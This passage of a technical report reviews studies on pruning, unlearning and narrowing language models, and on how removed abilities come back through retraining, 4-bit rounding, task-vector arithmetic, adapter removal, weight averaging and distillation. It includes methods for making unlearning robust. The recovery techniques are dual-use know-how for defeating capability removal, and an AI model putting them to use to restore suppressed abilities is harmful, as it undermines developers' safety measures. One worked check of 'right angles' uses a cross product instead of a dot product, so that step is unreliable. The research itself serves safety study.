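| Maths, 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 68.9 | 74.4 | 22.4 | 51.3 |
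| Code, 7 billion | 85.4 | 65.9 | 78.1 | 43.3 | 68.3 |
| Code, 1.5 billion | 62.8 | 32.9 | 44.5 | 6.7 | 31.1 |

After the heaviest pruning, retraining recovered between 43 and 59 per cent of what each model had lost. Part of the damage to the larger maths model was that it often failed to stop. With 35 per cent of its neurons removed, it ended nearly every reply in an endless loop, often after giving the right answer. Retraining reduced this to 18 per cent of replies.

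Siam and colleagues acknowledge that their score is low for a neuron that is very active on maths but slightly more active in conversation, so pruning removes it even though the model needs it for maths. This may be one reason why the specialty suffered so early.

Siam and colleagues also measured off-task effects, which few pruning studies do. Cutting the low-scoring neurons changed the models' answers to the passage questions and the conversations more than cutting random neurons did. But the measure only compares the pruned model's replies with the original's, so it shows that the replies changed, not that they became wrong. They did not repeat the measurement after retraining. It would have been useful to know whether training adapters only on maths or code also restored the conversations.

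Cutting the highest-scoring neurons had the opposite effect. Removing about 10 per cent of them reduced accuracy on the specialty to zero but left the off-task replies fairly stable. But a model can quickly recover from such a cut, as Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) found in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model with 66 million weights, to pick out names in news text, then zeroed the half of its neurons most associated with place names. The model's overall score for recognizing names fell from 0.937 to 0.034, and two passes through the training data brought it back to 0.915.

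Lo and colleagues found that the place-name concept had moved to earlier layers, and often to neurons that had responded to similar words before pruning. That suggests the model used what remained to relearn the concept. Its recovery in two passes is weak evidence that this made relearning faster, though, because the original fine-tuning took only three passes through the same data. A fresh copy of DistilBERT might also have learned the task in two passes, but the study did not test one.

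### Removing experts

Removing experts seems a natural way to narrow a mixture-of-experts model, since some experts are active mainly on one subject. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, tested this on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion weights and 256 experts per layer. For each of maths, science and code, they listed the 128 experts per layer that the router weighted most heavily. They then removed the experts that appeared on only one subject's list.

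| Experts removed | Competition maths | Science questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1 | 70.9 | 63.3 |
| Those only on the maths list | 67.3 | 69.2 | 65.3 |
| Those only on the science list | 79.3 | 59.1 | 61.1 |
| Those only on the code list | 78.7 | 71.7 | 55.7 |

Each removal lowered the score in its own subject by 7 to 12 points, leaving most of that ability in place, and barely affected the other subjects. Without its maths experts, the model still solved two-thirds of the competition problems before any attempt at recovery, so most of its maths ability must lie in experts it also uses for other subjects or in the parts of the network that every token passes through.

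Dong and colleagues then kept only the most useful experts for one subject, using 25 examples to choose them. With half of the experts gone, the average score across eight benchmarks was 66.6, compared with 67.2 for the full model. With three-quarters gone, it was 45.2, and a medical exam score fell from 92.7 to 26.6. In these runs they scored each version only on the subject they had kept. *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) kept half of a model's experts for one subject and scored it on others. The losses were very uneven, and were smaller when the subject kept was physics or psychology.

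An expert can also matter for reasons unrelated to subject matter. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that deleting three particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, to 59.9, compared with 8.7 after deleting three others. Without the first three, the model repeated itself and could no longer reason. If an ability vanishes when an evaluator removes an expert, that expert may have been supporting the whole network rather than storing the ability.

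Whole experts may be too coarse a unit for pruning. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) finds that certain neurons specialize in particular subjects, and that some of these neurons are inside experts that also serve other subjects. Six models kept about 90 to 98 per cent of their performance when pruned to the 75 per cent of neurons that mattered most across several subjects.

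### A translator cut from a general model

In *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026) deleted experts from GPT-OSS-20B to make something close to the translation tool imagined at the start of this report. They had the model translate sample texts, measured how much weight the router gave each expert, and removed the least-used ones, with deeper cuts in the middle layers. For the heaviest cuts, they added recovery tuning, training the pruned model on 10,000 translations written by the original model.

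The table shows the average quality of translations between English and five other languages on two standard test sets. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a broken reply scores 0.

| Experts removed | Billions of weights left | Recovery tuning | FLORES | WMT24++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.9 | No | 0.942 | 0.830 |
| 50% | 11.3 | No | 0.930 | 0.812 |
| 69% | 7.8 | No | 0.859 | 0.734 |
| 69% | 7.8 | Yes | 0.904 | 0.786 |
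| 75% | 6.6 | Yes | 0.902 | 0.789 |
| 87.5% | 4.2 | No | fails on every input | fails on every input |
| 87.5% | 4.2 | Yes | 0.871 | 0.747 |

Removing half of the experts caused almost no loss. When more than about two-thirds were removed, the untuned models broke down quickly, producing malformed replies and endless reasoning loops. According to the abstract, tuning recovers the original performance after a 75 per cent cut, but the scores are about 0.04 lower, and recovery was weaker for Egyptian Arabic and Bengali. TranslateGemma-4B, a Google translation model about the same size as the smallest version, scored 0.945 and 0.852.

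A model that fails on every input and then translates well after 10,000 examples almost certainly did not learn to translate from those examples. Martin and colleagues think the pruning mostly disrupted the model's ability to carry out the task from start to finish. Even badly damaged models could score well on the translations they completed, though those were probably the easy ones.

They tested only translation, which they list as a limitation. So it isn't known whether the version with 4.2 billion weights can still multiply 17 by 24, or how much training it would need to learn how. Deleting seven-eighths of the experts may well narrow a model far more drastically than fine-tuning does, but nobody has shown that it removed the off-task abilities.

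### Does recovery training restore skills or teach them again?

Ghita, Desai and Boier (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation*, come closest to answering this report's question for off-task abilities. They pruned Qwen3-32B in stages to 16 per cent of its weights. After each stage, they trained the smaller model on the original model's answers to sort financial headlines into 35 types of event. Scores on general-knowledge tests collapsed well before headline-sorting performance did.

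When the smaller model learned only the label for each headline, its general knowledge stayed at the pruned level or fell further, depending on the training method. When it also learned from the original model's written reasoning about the headlines, it regained some general knowledge. The abstract describes this as recovering knowledge that pruning "erases". But reasoning about company news can hardly teach the answers to a general-knowledge test, so some of that knowledge probably survived pruning. The training may instead have restored a more basic skill, such as thinking through a question before answering it. Either way, training on written reasoning for a narrow task broadened the model's abilities, which is the opposite of what a developer who prunes a model to remove abilities would want.

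Training a model on the skill it lost gives less clear evidence, because the training can teach the skill anew as well as restore it. NVIDIA's Minitron models show how large the head start from surviving weights can be. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan, Sreenivas and colleagues (2024) ranked the neurons, attention heads and layers of Nemotron-4 15B, a general model, by how active they were on 1,024 sample texts. They made pruned versions about half the model's size and trained them to match the original's probabilities for each next token. After 1.8 billion tokens, the pruned models' prediction error on new text was between 2.05 and 2.16. A network of the same size that started from random weights had an error of 3.95 after the same amount of text. On average, it gave the actual next token less than a sixth of the probability that the best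 pruned model did.

The finished eight-billion-weight Minitron used 94 billion tokens, compared with 3.8 trillion for Nemotron-3 8B, an earlier NVIDIA model of the same size trained from scratch. Minitron did better on most tests, including a broad academic exam (63.8 against 54.7) and grade-school maths (51.3 against 24.0). With Nemotron-3 as the control, Minitron saved at least 97.5% of the tokens. Nemotron-3 is a poor control, though, because the two models had different training data and only Minitron had a teacher.

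The retraining did more than restore Minitron's lost abilities, since its maths score ended slightly above the 48.5 of the model it was pruned from. The training text was a broad mix like the one the original had learned from, so it gave fresh practice in every general skill. Reviving a heavily pruned model this way takes far more compute than the brief retraining that brings back an unlearned fact, and most people who might download such a model couldn't do it.

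Pruning a larger model and then distilling it into the result is now a common way to make small models. *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) applied the Minitron recipe to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, again with 94 billion tokens. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of models that the French company Mistral made by repeating these two steps, and says the process can be seen as continued pretraining of the parent. But how much the pruned weights help depends on the cut. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) found that the structure inherited from a single deep cut to an ordinary model gave little advantage, while weights taken from the experts in a mixture-of-experts model made a better starting point.

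Anyone restoring a pruned model's general skills also has to choose what to train on. A study by He and colleagues found that pruning damages some abilities much more than others. They grouped instruction data by the kind of ability it exercises, and took most of the training examples from the groups where the pruned model's predictions had moved furthest from the original's. With 4 to 20 per cent of the usual data, this method beat standard ways of choosing examples, but it needs the original model for comparison.

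### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantization stores each weight as a multiple of a fixed step. In a simple version, the step depends on the largest weight in a group and on the number of bits, N:

step = largest absolute weight ÷ 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.00625 at 8 bits.

Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.31 to 0.33. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.3, so the 0.02 update vanishes. At 8 bits, they round to 0.3125 and 0.33125, and nearly all of the update survives. An unlearned model rounded to 4 bits can therefore end up close to the rounded original, with its old knowledge intact.

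Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that quantization can undo unlearning because the weight changes are too small to survive rounding. Unlearning usually runs at a very low learning rate, at most 0.00001 in the benchmarks they looked at, to protect the rest of the model. They say that a change must exceed the rounding step to show up, which is too strict. With a step of 0.1, a weight that moves from 0.34 to 0.36 goes from 0.3 to 0.4 after rounding. If weights are spread evenly, an update of 0.02 changes the rounded values of a fifth of them, each by five times the intended amount. The average change is still 0.02, but it is concentrated in a fifth of the weights. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) offers a reason why unlearning tolerates these jumps poorly,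 which is that the forgetting depends on a few sharp directions in the weights, where a little noise is enough to undo it.

Zhang and colleagues made models unlearn news articles or the Harry Potter novels. Their main methods used gradient ascent or a gentler related method called negative preference optimization (NPO). To protect the retain set, they combined this with either ordinary training on retain-set text or a penalty for changing the model's predictions on it. The table shows how closely the models' continuations of Harry Potter passages matched the real text, with 100 a perfect match. The control was not fine-tuned on the novels.

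| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Control | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent with penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO with retain training | 0.4 | 66.0 |
| NPO with penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |

Across these methods, both datasets and several measures, the unlearned models at full precision kept an average of 21 per cent of the knowledge they were meant to lose. After 4-bit rounding, they kept 83 per cent. The second figure seems to use the rounded original as its baseline. For gradient ascent with the penalty, Zhang and colleagues report 89 per cent, which is 75.6 out of 85.3, but the figure would be 76 per cent against the original at full precision. Some of the text is easy to guess, so a fairer test subtracts the control's score from both 75.6 and 85.3, which gives 62.0 out of 71.7, or 86 per cent.

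Rounding involved no training, extra data or clever prompt, so the text must already have been in the weights. It is therefore one of the clearest demonstrations of a suppressed ability, and one of the easiest known ways for anyone who holds the weights to recover one. Rounding to 8 bits changed the Harry Potter scores of these four models by less than a point. On the news articles, GPTQ and AWQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to adjust their rounding, restored about as much as plain 4-bit rounding did.

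Rounding also partly reversed the damage that unlearning had done to other abilities. On the news data, NPO without any protection for the retain set had cut the model's score on questions about retained articles from 55.2 to zero, and 4-bit rounding raised it to 27.9. But rounding lowered the original model's score from 55.2 to 48.2, which limits how much it can restore.

### Fixes, and studies that disagree

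The obvious remedy is to make bigger changes to the weights. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the network that responded most to the forget set. For gradient ascent with the penalty, this lowered the match with the Harry Potter text after 4-bit rounding from 75.6 to 16.4. The model's score on related material it was meant to keep also fell, from 51.3 to 35.5. With another method, the remedy left the model unable to answer any of a set of factual questions. The remedy worked better on memorized text than on knowledge of the books. For NPO with the penalty, the score on questions about the plot was slightly higher with the remedy (36.9) than without it (34.2).

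Several newer methods are meant to avoid this drawback. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) changes only selected layers, and *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) unlearns through adapters so that the change survives rounding. *KUDA* (2026) reports no consistent recovery at either 8 or 4 bits, though 4-bit rounding somewhat reduced the models' general performance. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), rounding to 4 bits raised the score on questions about the forgotten news articles by 9.4 points, to 28.8. Some of the knowledge may have returned, but the model still scored below the 35.4 of a control model that had never seen the articles.

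Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, found smaller recoveries than Zhang and colleagues did. They made Llama 3 8B forget invented authors from the TOFU benchmark, using adapters on top of a base model already stored in 4 bits, and then simulated rounding the adapters. They report testing seven methods, but three had failed to make the model forget, and it still answered 58 to 64 per cent of the questions. Among the other four, 4-bit rounding raised accuracy on the forgotten authors most for gradient ascent, from 2.8 to 26.2 per cent. For gradient difference, accuracy rose from 0.8 to 15.1 per cent.

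The paper's claim that 8-bit rounding is harmless is harder to accept. After 8-bit rounding, accuracy on the authors the model was meant to forget was zero for every method, including the three that had not made the model forget anything. Rounding that cuts accuracy from 60 per cent to zero has probably broken something. The paper's fix keeps forgotten facts hidden at 4 bits, but accuracy on the authors the model should remember drops from about 52 per cent to under 5.

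Khan and Sohel also report that the recovery disappeared when they merged the adapters into the main weights and rounded the result to 4 bits, which is closer to how a company would ship a model. This may support the adapter remedy rather than contradict Zhang and colleagues, since these models were unlearned through adapters. Xu and colleagues' Yi-6B model regained nothing from rounding after 100 unlearning requests, but its weights had also changed a great deal, so rounding would have had to hide a much larger update.

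*Reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, a small study, found strong recovery with the same benchmark and a similar Llama model. It is someone's first research project, a forum's automated filter rejected the post, and it misstates the size of the benchmark, so it deserves little weight alone, but its quantization result fits the larger studies. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the average probability that the model gave to the correct answers about forgotten authors from 0.03 to 0.67 after unlearning with gradient difference, and from 0.07 to 0.65 after RMU. The increase was only from 0.09 to 0.21 after SimNPO, a variant of NPO that had changed the weights two to four times as much.

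The study then zeroed the smallest weights instead of rounding them, which the others hadn't tried. With 20 per cent of the weights gone, the probability reached 0.98 after gradient difference and 0.96 after RMU. With 30 per cent gone, it was about 0.94 for all three methods, close to the 0.99 of the model before unlearning. The suggested reason is that unlearning made many of its largest changes in weights already close to zero, which this kind of pruning removes first. If larger studies confirm this result, a developer who prunes an unlearned model to save memory could restore the forgotten material without noticing, because the model's general scores held steady or improved after pruning.

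## Adding, subtracting and merging weights

Rounding can undo unlearning because an unlearned model's weights are often still close to the ones it started from. For the same reason, someone who also has those starting weights, or another model made from them, can often restore a lost ability by adding, subtracting or averaging weights, usually with no training.

### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a model's weights before fine-tuning from its weights afterwards, and called the difference a task vector:

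τ = θ(fine-tuned) − θ(base)

Here θ stands for the whole list of weights. Suppose a model has only two weights, 0.50 and 0.20, and training on translation changes them to 0.53 and 0.18. The translation vector is then (0.03, −0.02). An engineer can add any multiple λ of this vector to the base model:

θ(new) = θ(base) + λτ

| λ | New weights | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.53, 0.18) | The translation model |
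| 0.5 | (0.515, 0.19) | A model halfway between the two |
| −1 | (0.47, 0.22) | A model pushed away from translation |

Vectors for different tasks can also be added together. If training the same base model on coding gives the vector (0.02, 0.03), adding this and the translation vector to the base gives (0.55, 0.21). Ideally, this model can both translate and write code.

Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction on CLIP, a model that matches images to text, using eight recognition tasks such as identifying car models, handwritten digits and satellite photographs. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest version lowered its accuracy on that task from 64.8 to 19.0 per cent on average, while its accuracy on ImageNet, a general image test, fell from 75.5 to 72.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same amount but task accuracy by only about four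 points, so the direction of the change matters.

Subtraction is therefore a way of narrowing a model, but anyone who has the vector can add it back and recover the original weights.

Adding vectors also worked well. With two vectors added, the models kept on average 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of separate specialists, and with all eight they kept 91.2 per cent. Ilharco and colleagues also reported that average accuracy rose as they added more vectors. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) points out in an appendix that this average includes tasks whose vectors had not yet been added, so it rises because more tasks are covered, not because merging improves. The fairer comparison is with a single model trained on all eight tasks, which kept 99.4 per cent.

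### When the vectors interfere

Ilharco and colleagues found that vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, and speculated that this is why adding them works. The two invented vectors above are exactly at right angles, since 0.03 × 0.02 − 0.02 × 0.03 = 0, so their sum moves the weights just as far in the translation direction as the translation vector alone. But a neural network's output isn't a linear function of its weights, and *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that Ilharco and colleagues never tested whether right angles are necessary.

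*Model Merging* (2026) gives a sufficient condition for task arithmetic to work: each vector changes the model's output only on inputs from its own task. A specialist that has lost its maths ability already breaks this condition, because its medical or legal training changed its answers to maths questions. So there is least reason to expect vectors to add cleanly in the models that most need repair.

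Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured interference in what merged models output. For each possible next token, they predicted the score that a merged model would give if its two vectors had no effect on each other:

predicted score = score with vector A + score with vector B − score of the base model

They measured how far the merged model's probabilities were from this prediction, then divided by how far the merged model had moved from the base. A ratio of zero means that the vectors add perfectly. In a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, they merged coding with safe answering and, separately, coding with maths. The ratio for the safe-answering merge was higher than for the maths merge by 6.0 percentage points on coding prompts and 7.6 points on general instructions, but by only 0.1 points on maths prompts. How well the vectors appear to add can therefore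 depend on which prompts are used to test the merged model.

The prompt format mattered as much. On 60 public coding prompts in plain form, the gap was 6.9 points. It shrank to 0.3 when Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts in the template used for fine-tuning, and was 12.5 in a chat template that the fine-tuning had never used. Running the generated programs did not reliably reveal the gap either. The ratio measures departure from simple addition, not wrong answers, and a companion study traced the shrinkage to a change in the ratio's denominator rather than in the interaction itself. Even so, an evaluator who tests a merged model only in its training format could miss remaining interference.

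*Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) offers a check that needs no prompts. For each weight, it compares the changes that the different specialists made:

coherence = (average change)² ÷ average of the squared changes

In the invented example, translation and coding both raise the weight that starts at 0.50, so its coherence is 0.96. They push the other weight in opposite directions, so its coherence is 0.04. The calculation takes about two minutes of ordinary processor time for a model with seven billion weights.

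The measure misses damage the specialists share, because identical vectors count as perfectly coherent even if they are harmful. If several specialists lost their arithmetic ability through the same change to the weights, averaging their weights would not restore the ability.

### Detaching an adapter

A low-rank adapter replaces a weight matrix W with

W + BA

where B and A are long, thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 16 adds a B of 4,096 by 16 and an A of 16 by 4,096, or about 131,000 numbers, and training changes only those.

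Anyone who has W and BA separately can load W alone and recover the general model exactly, without training or data. For the voice-command version of Qwen2.5-7B that Tang and colleagues tested, this would fully restore the maths and programming scores that their side network restored only in part. Undoing only some of the changes can recover much less. Tang and colleagues also tried a pruning method that undoes the weight changes it rates least useful. On the same model, it raised the score on one set of programming problems only from 1.8 to 14.0 and left maths at zero, although on the contract-clause version it raised maths from 3.6 to 28.5.

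The holder can also swap adapters. Tang and colleagues trained 12 for each of their two general models, so an engineer can turn a single copy of Qwen into any of 12 specialists, or back into the general model, by changing one small file.

A developer can prevent this by merging the adapter, which means computing W′ = W + BA and releasing only W′. Someone who has only W′ can't directly tell which part of each number came from the adapter. As an exception, *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) closely reconstructed an image generator's original weights from five models with different merged adapters, although simply averaging the five barely helped. Someone who has the adapter can subtract BA to recover W, apart from small rounding errors, or larger ones if the developer stored W′ in 4 bits. Someone who already has W doesn't need to subtract anything.

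### Averaging with the parent

Full fine-tuning leaves no adapter to detach, but someone with the original model can average the two sets of weights:

θ(merged) = (1 − α) θ(parent) + α θ(specialized) = θ(parent) + ατ

Averaging a specialist's weights with its parent's is the same as scaling the specialist's task vector by a factor α. Setting α to 1 gives the specialist, and setting it to 0 gives the parent. For a model with an adapter, the averaged weights are W + αBA.

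Abro and Tahir compared their repair method with a plain half-and-half average, which did well. The table gives their scores for three versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The general tests are grade-school maths (GSM8K) and trivia questions (TriviaQA).

| Specialty | General test | Parent | Specialist | Average | Specialty score: parent | Specialist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Maths | 93.0 | 1.1 | 85.9 | 63.1 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
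| Working out what a pronoun refers to | Maths | 93.0 | 57.1 | 91.7 | 63.9 | 89.7 | 85.8 |
| Judging answers to search questions | Trivia | 47.7 | 35.9 | 52.9 | 49.7 | 96.5 | 96.3 |

In the medical case, applying half of the task vector produced the whole gain in medical accuracy and lowered the maths score by only seven points. Applying the other half did not improve medical accuracy further and removed almost all of the remaining maths score. The loss in maths therefore looks more like a threshold effect than a steady decline.

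Fine-tuning also improves some general skills, and averaging loses part of that improvement. The pronoun specialist's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, had risen from 50.6 to 87.3 per cent, but the averaged model scored only 60.3 per cent. Across all 14 of Abro and Tahir's specialists, averaging reversed about 76 per cent of the damage and kept 97.5 per cent of the specialty scores, but only about 56 per cent of the gains in general skills.

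In *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025) studied a loss of ability in NatureLM-audio, a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with an adapter trained for about two million steps, mostly on animal sounds. When asked for only the common name or only the scientific name of the animal in a recording, the model was right 60 to 80 per cent of the time. When asked for both names in one prompt, it was right 6 per cent of the time on marine mammals and 12 per cent on birds, and it sometimes began describing the animal's behaviour.

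Scaling the adapter down to α ≈ 0.7 raised these scores to 45 and 63 per cent. Below 0.5 they dropped sharply because the model was losing its knowledge of animal sounds. Accuracy on the single-name prompts fell steadily as α decreased. The merged model was also better at choosing the right species from 40 listed names when the species' family was missing from its training, though its score rose only from 0.09 to 0.28 out of 1.

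Merging did more here than restore the parent's skill, because neither model had a usable ability to give both names. The parent had learned little about animal sounds, and the specialist could barely follow an unfamiliar instruction.

### When the parent is too far away

Averaging two models depends on their being connected, meaning that the error stays low along the straight line between their weights. Networks are usually connected if they share the early part of their training, but they lose this property as their weights diverge. Ilharco and colleagues saw a sign of this when they raised the learning rate. Accuracy fell gradually for their individual specialists but much faster for the summed models.

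Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, found that averaging a model's weights with its parent's often fails for models that developers release. They counted the questions a model got right before a change and wrong afterwards, and the reverse, and corrected both counts for lucky guesses. Mixing even a little of the parent into Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a programming model, made it worse. OpenThinker3-7B, a reasoning model, got much worse. OpenThinker-7B, an earlier model in the same series, improved slightly overall but got a moderate number of questions wrong that it had previously got right.

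Harmon and colleagues suggest two explanations. They merged only two models at a time, while earlier studies often merged eight or more, and their models may have moved further from their parents than is usual in such work. Abro and Tahir also merged only two models and got good results, which favours the second explanation. The difference in training fits it too, since Qwen2.5-Coder went through continued pretraining on a very large collection of code, while Abro and Tahir's specialists each made three passes over one modest dataset. But Harmon and colleagues did not measure how far their models had moved, so this is still a guess.

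Models of different shapes can't be averaged, because their matrices have no matching entries. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) tries to get around this by comparing how fine-tuning changes different models' behaviour on a shared set of inputs, and transferring that change instead of the weights.

### Merging with a sibling

Someone without the parent may still have a sibling, another model fine-tuned from the same parent, but the evidence for merging with a sibling is more limited. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) trained image classifiers to use special cues in addition to general knowledge, then averaged the classifiers' weights. Knowledge shared by both models was preserved or even improved, while knowledge found in only one faded quickly. Averaging two stages of a single model's training preserved more knowledge than averaging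 two separately trained models.

Merging a narrowed model with a sibling from the same parent is promising for a general skill that both partly kept. It is less promising for a skill that only the sibling still has, unless the sibling gets most of the weight. In merges of several language specialists, *MergeBench* (2025) found that scaling down the task vectors kept the result nearer the parent and preserved more of the parent's knowledge. Merging siblings therefore seems to restore general skills largely by moving the model back towards the parent.

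Two unlearning studies used merging for a different purpose, to improve unlearning. *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) combined image generators that had each unlearned a different concept, and found that all of them had stayed close to the pretrained weights. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merged two language models with complementary faults to balance forgetting against general ability. Neither study shows how much forgotten material would return if an unlearned model were averaged with the original. Such a test would reveal little about the unlearned model anyway, because the original still has all of that material.

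### What the parent contributes

Averaging a specialist with its parent has the same problem. As with Abro and Tahir's repair, the maths ability may have come from the parent's weights. The averaged model's score is good evidence that the specialist is near a capable parent, but not of how much maths ability the specialist still has on its own.

Someone who has the parent therefore gains little by restoring an ability that the developer tried to remove from the child, because the parent already has that ability in full. For maths alone, the parent of the medical model is better than the merged model and takes no work. Merging is useful to those who want both skills in one model, such as a hospital that needs its medical assistant to calculate doses, or a biologist who wants both names for a bird.

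Restoring general abilities this way depends almost entirely on having access to the right second model. Averaging takes little skill and only two multiplications and one addition per weight, which is trivial next to even brief retraining. For derivatives of Llama or Qwen, the parent is free to download. If a company fine-tunes a private model and releases only the merged result, outsiders have nothing to average it with and must use prompts, retraining or rounding instead. Retraining may still be faster because the released model's weights are close to its parent's, if distance in weights turns out to predict how fast a model relearns. How much a freely available parent should count against calling the child a less capable system is a separate question.

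## Distillation into fresh weights

Almost all the derivatives described so far kept weights from the original model, and those weights were usually the reason recovery was easy. A developer can avoid passing on those weights by training a new network, with random starting weights, to imitate the narrowed model's outputs. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether this training also transfers hidden abilities.

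### Same outputs, different weights

They began with a model that imitated a control as closely as possible. They pretrained a network of about 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and trained a control of the same design on only the English. In a parallel experiment, a network of about 300 million weights learned addition, subtraction, multiplication and division from equations and short word problems. For its control, they replaced the multiplication and division with extra English text.

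Lee and colleagues call such a control an oracle, and their procedure oracle matching. They trained the bilingual model until its next-token probabilities nearly equalled the control's, on Korean text as well as English. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p × log(p ÷ q)

Here p is the control's probability for a token, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. D is zero only if the two models give every token the same probability. If the control gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the student gives them 0.9 and 0.1, D is about 0.51. Matching took a full pass through the pretraining data, and the gap fell almost to zero. The researchers also trained a randomly initialized network to match the same control.

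They then retrained all three models for 500 steps on Korean (about eight million tokens) or on multiplication and division (about two million). To imitate a skilled attacker, they tried ten learning rates and took the best result at each point. The model that had once had the skill relearned it much faster than the control learned it. The randomly initialized student learned it at about the same speed as the control.

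So two models can behave identically and still differ in latent ability. A single training step shows how. Let J be a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes, and let g be the direction in which the outputs need to move to reduce the error. A step with learning rate η changes the outputs by roughly

η J Jᵀ g

Two models with the same outputs have the same g, but their J can differ because it depends on the weights. If the weights still encode Korean, a small change to them can improve many Korean predictions at once.

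The imitation was not quite perfect, but that does not seem to explain the fast relearning, because the randomly initialized student also fell slightly short of a perfect match and relearned slowly. This is a problem for unlearning methods that train a model towards better outputs. Lee and colleagues gave their model an ideal target and far more training than unlearning normally gets, and this still only suppressed the ability.

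### Unlearning first, then distilling

A developer who already had a control model could simply release it, so Lee and colleagues instead used an unlearned model as the teacher, in a procedure they call Unlearn-and-Distill.

1. They made the original model unlearn Korean, or multiplication and division, by gradient difference, RMU or a third method, MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probabilities evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. This took labelled examples amounting to less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining data.
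2. They created a network of the same size with random weights.
3. They trained the new network to match the unlearned model's probabilities on the pretraining text, with no labels, for as many steps as the original pretraining.

The student processes Korean text in step 3 but learns little from it, because it is trained to match the teacher's predictions rather than the actual next token. MaxEnt had raised the teacher's prediction error on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the score of about 12.45 for a model that gives every token in the 256,000-token vocabulary the same probability. The teacher's error on English barely changed, from 4.94 to 4.99.

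With every unlearning method Lee and colleagues used, the students relearned more slowly than the unlearned models they had copied, and some were almost as slow as the control. The result was weakest for RMU in arithmetic, where the teacher was poor. That teacher solved 62 per cent of additions and subtractions and still got 6.8 per cent of multiplications and divisions right, compared with 80 and 1.3 per cent for the MaxEnt teacher. A student copies its teacher's faults, including any ability that unlearning failed to remove.

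Lee and colleagues suggest that this fits easily into existing practice, since developers already distill large models into smaller ones to save money. How much they save depends on where the student's weights come from. The Minitron students, for example, were pruned copies of their teacher, so they inherited many of its weights and perhaps its suppressed abilities. The evidence here comes from students that started from random weights, so we can conclude little from it about pruned students.

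### Damaging the weights instead of replacing them

Distilling into a fresh network costs about as much as pretraining it. To make this cheaper, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. They change every weight θ to

θ′ = (1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is a random number of the kind used to start a new network, α sets how much of the old weight to replace, and β scales the noise. Suppose a weight is 0.50, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.2. The new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.212. Setting α to 0 changes nothing, and setting both α and β to 1 gives a completely fresh network. The undamaged unlearned model then acts as the teacher until the damaged copy regains at least 95 per cent of its performance on the retain set, or has been through the pretraining data once.

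In this example, shrinking the weight accounts for nearly all of the change, and the noise adds only 0.012. Lee and colleagues found that α mattered much more than β, and that shrinking with no noise could also work. This is a little surprising, because shrinking destroys no information and can be undone by multiplying every weight by 2.5. The old structure must disappear during the repair, perhaps because the same training update changes a small weight by a larger proportion. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a similar blend of trained and random weights, but applies it repeatedly.

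To compare settings, they measured how far UNDO closes the gap between ordinary unlearning and the control:

robustness = (unlearned model's score − UNDO model's score) ÷ (unlearned model's score − control's score)

If, after relearning, the unlearned model scores 80 per cent on the forbidden ability, the control 20 and the UNDO model 35 (invented figures), robustness is (80 − 35)/(80 − 20), or 0.75. Larger values of α gave more robustness but needed more repair. An α of 0.2 helped noticeably for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55.

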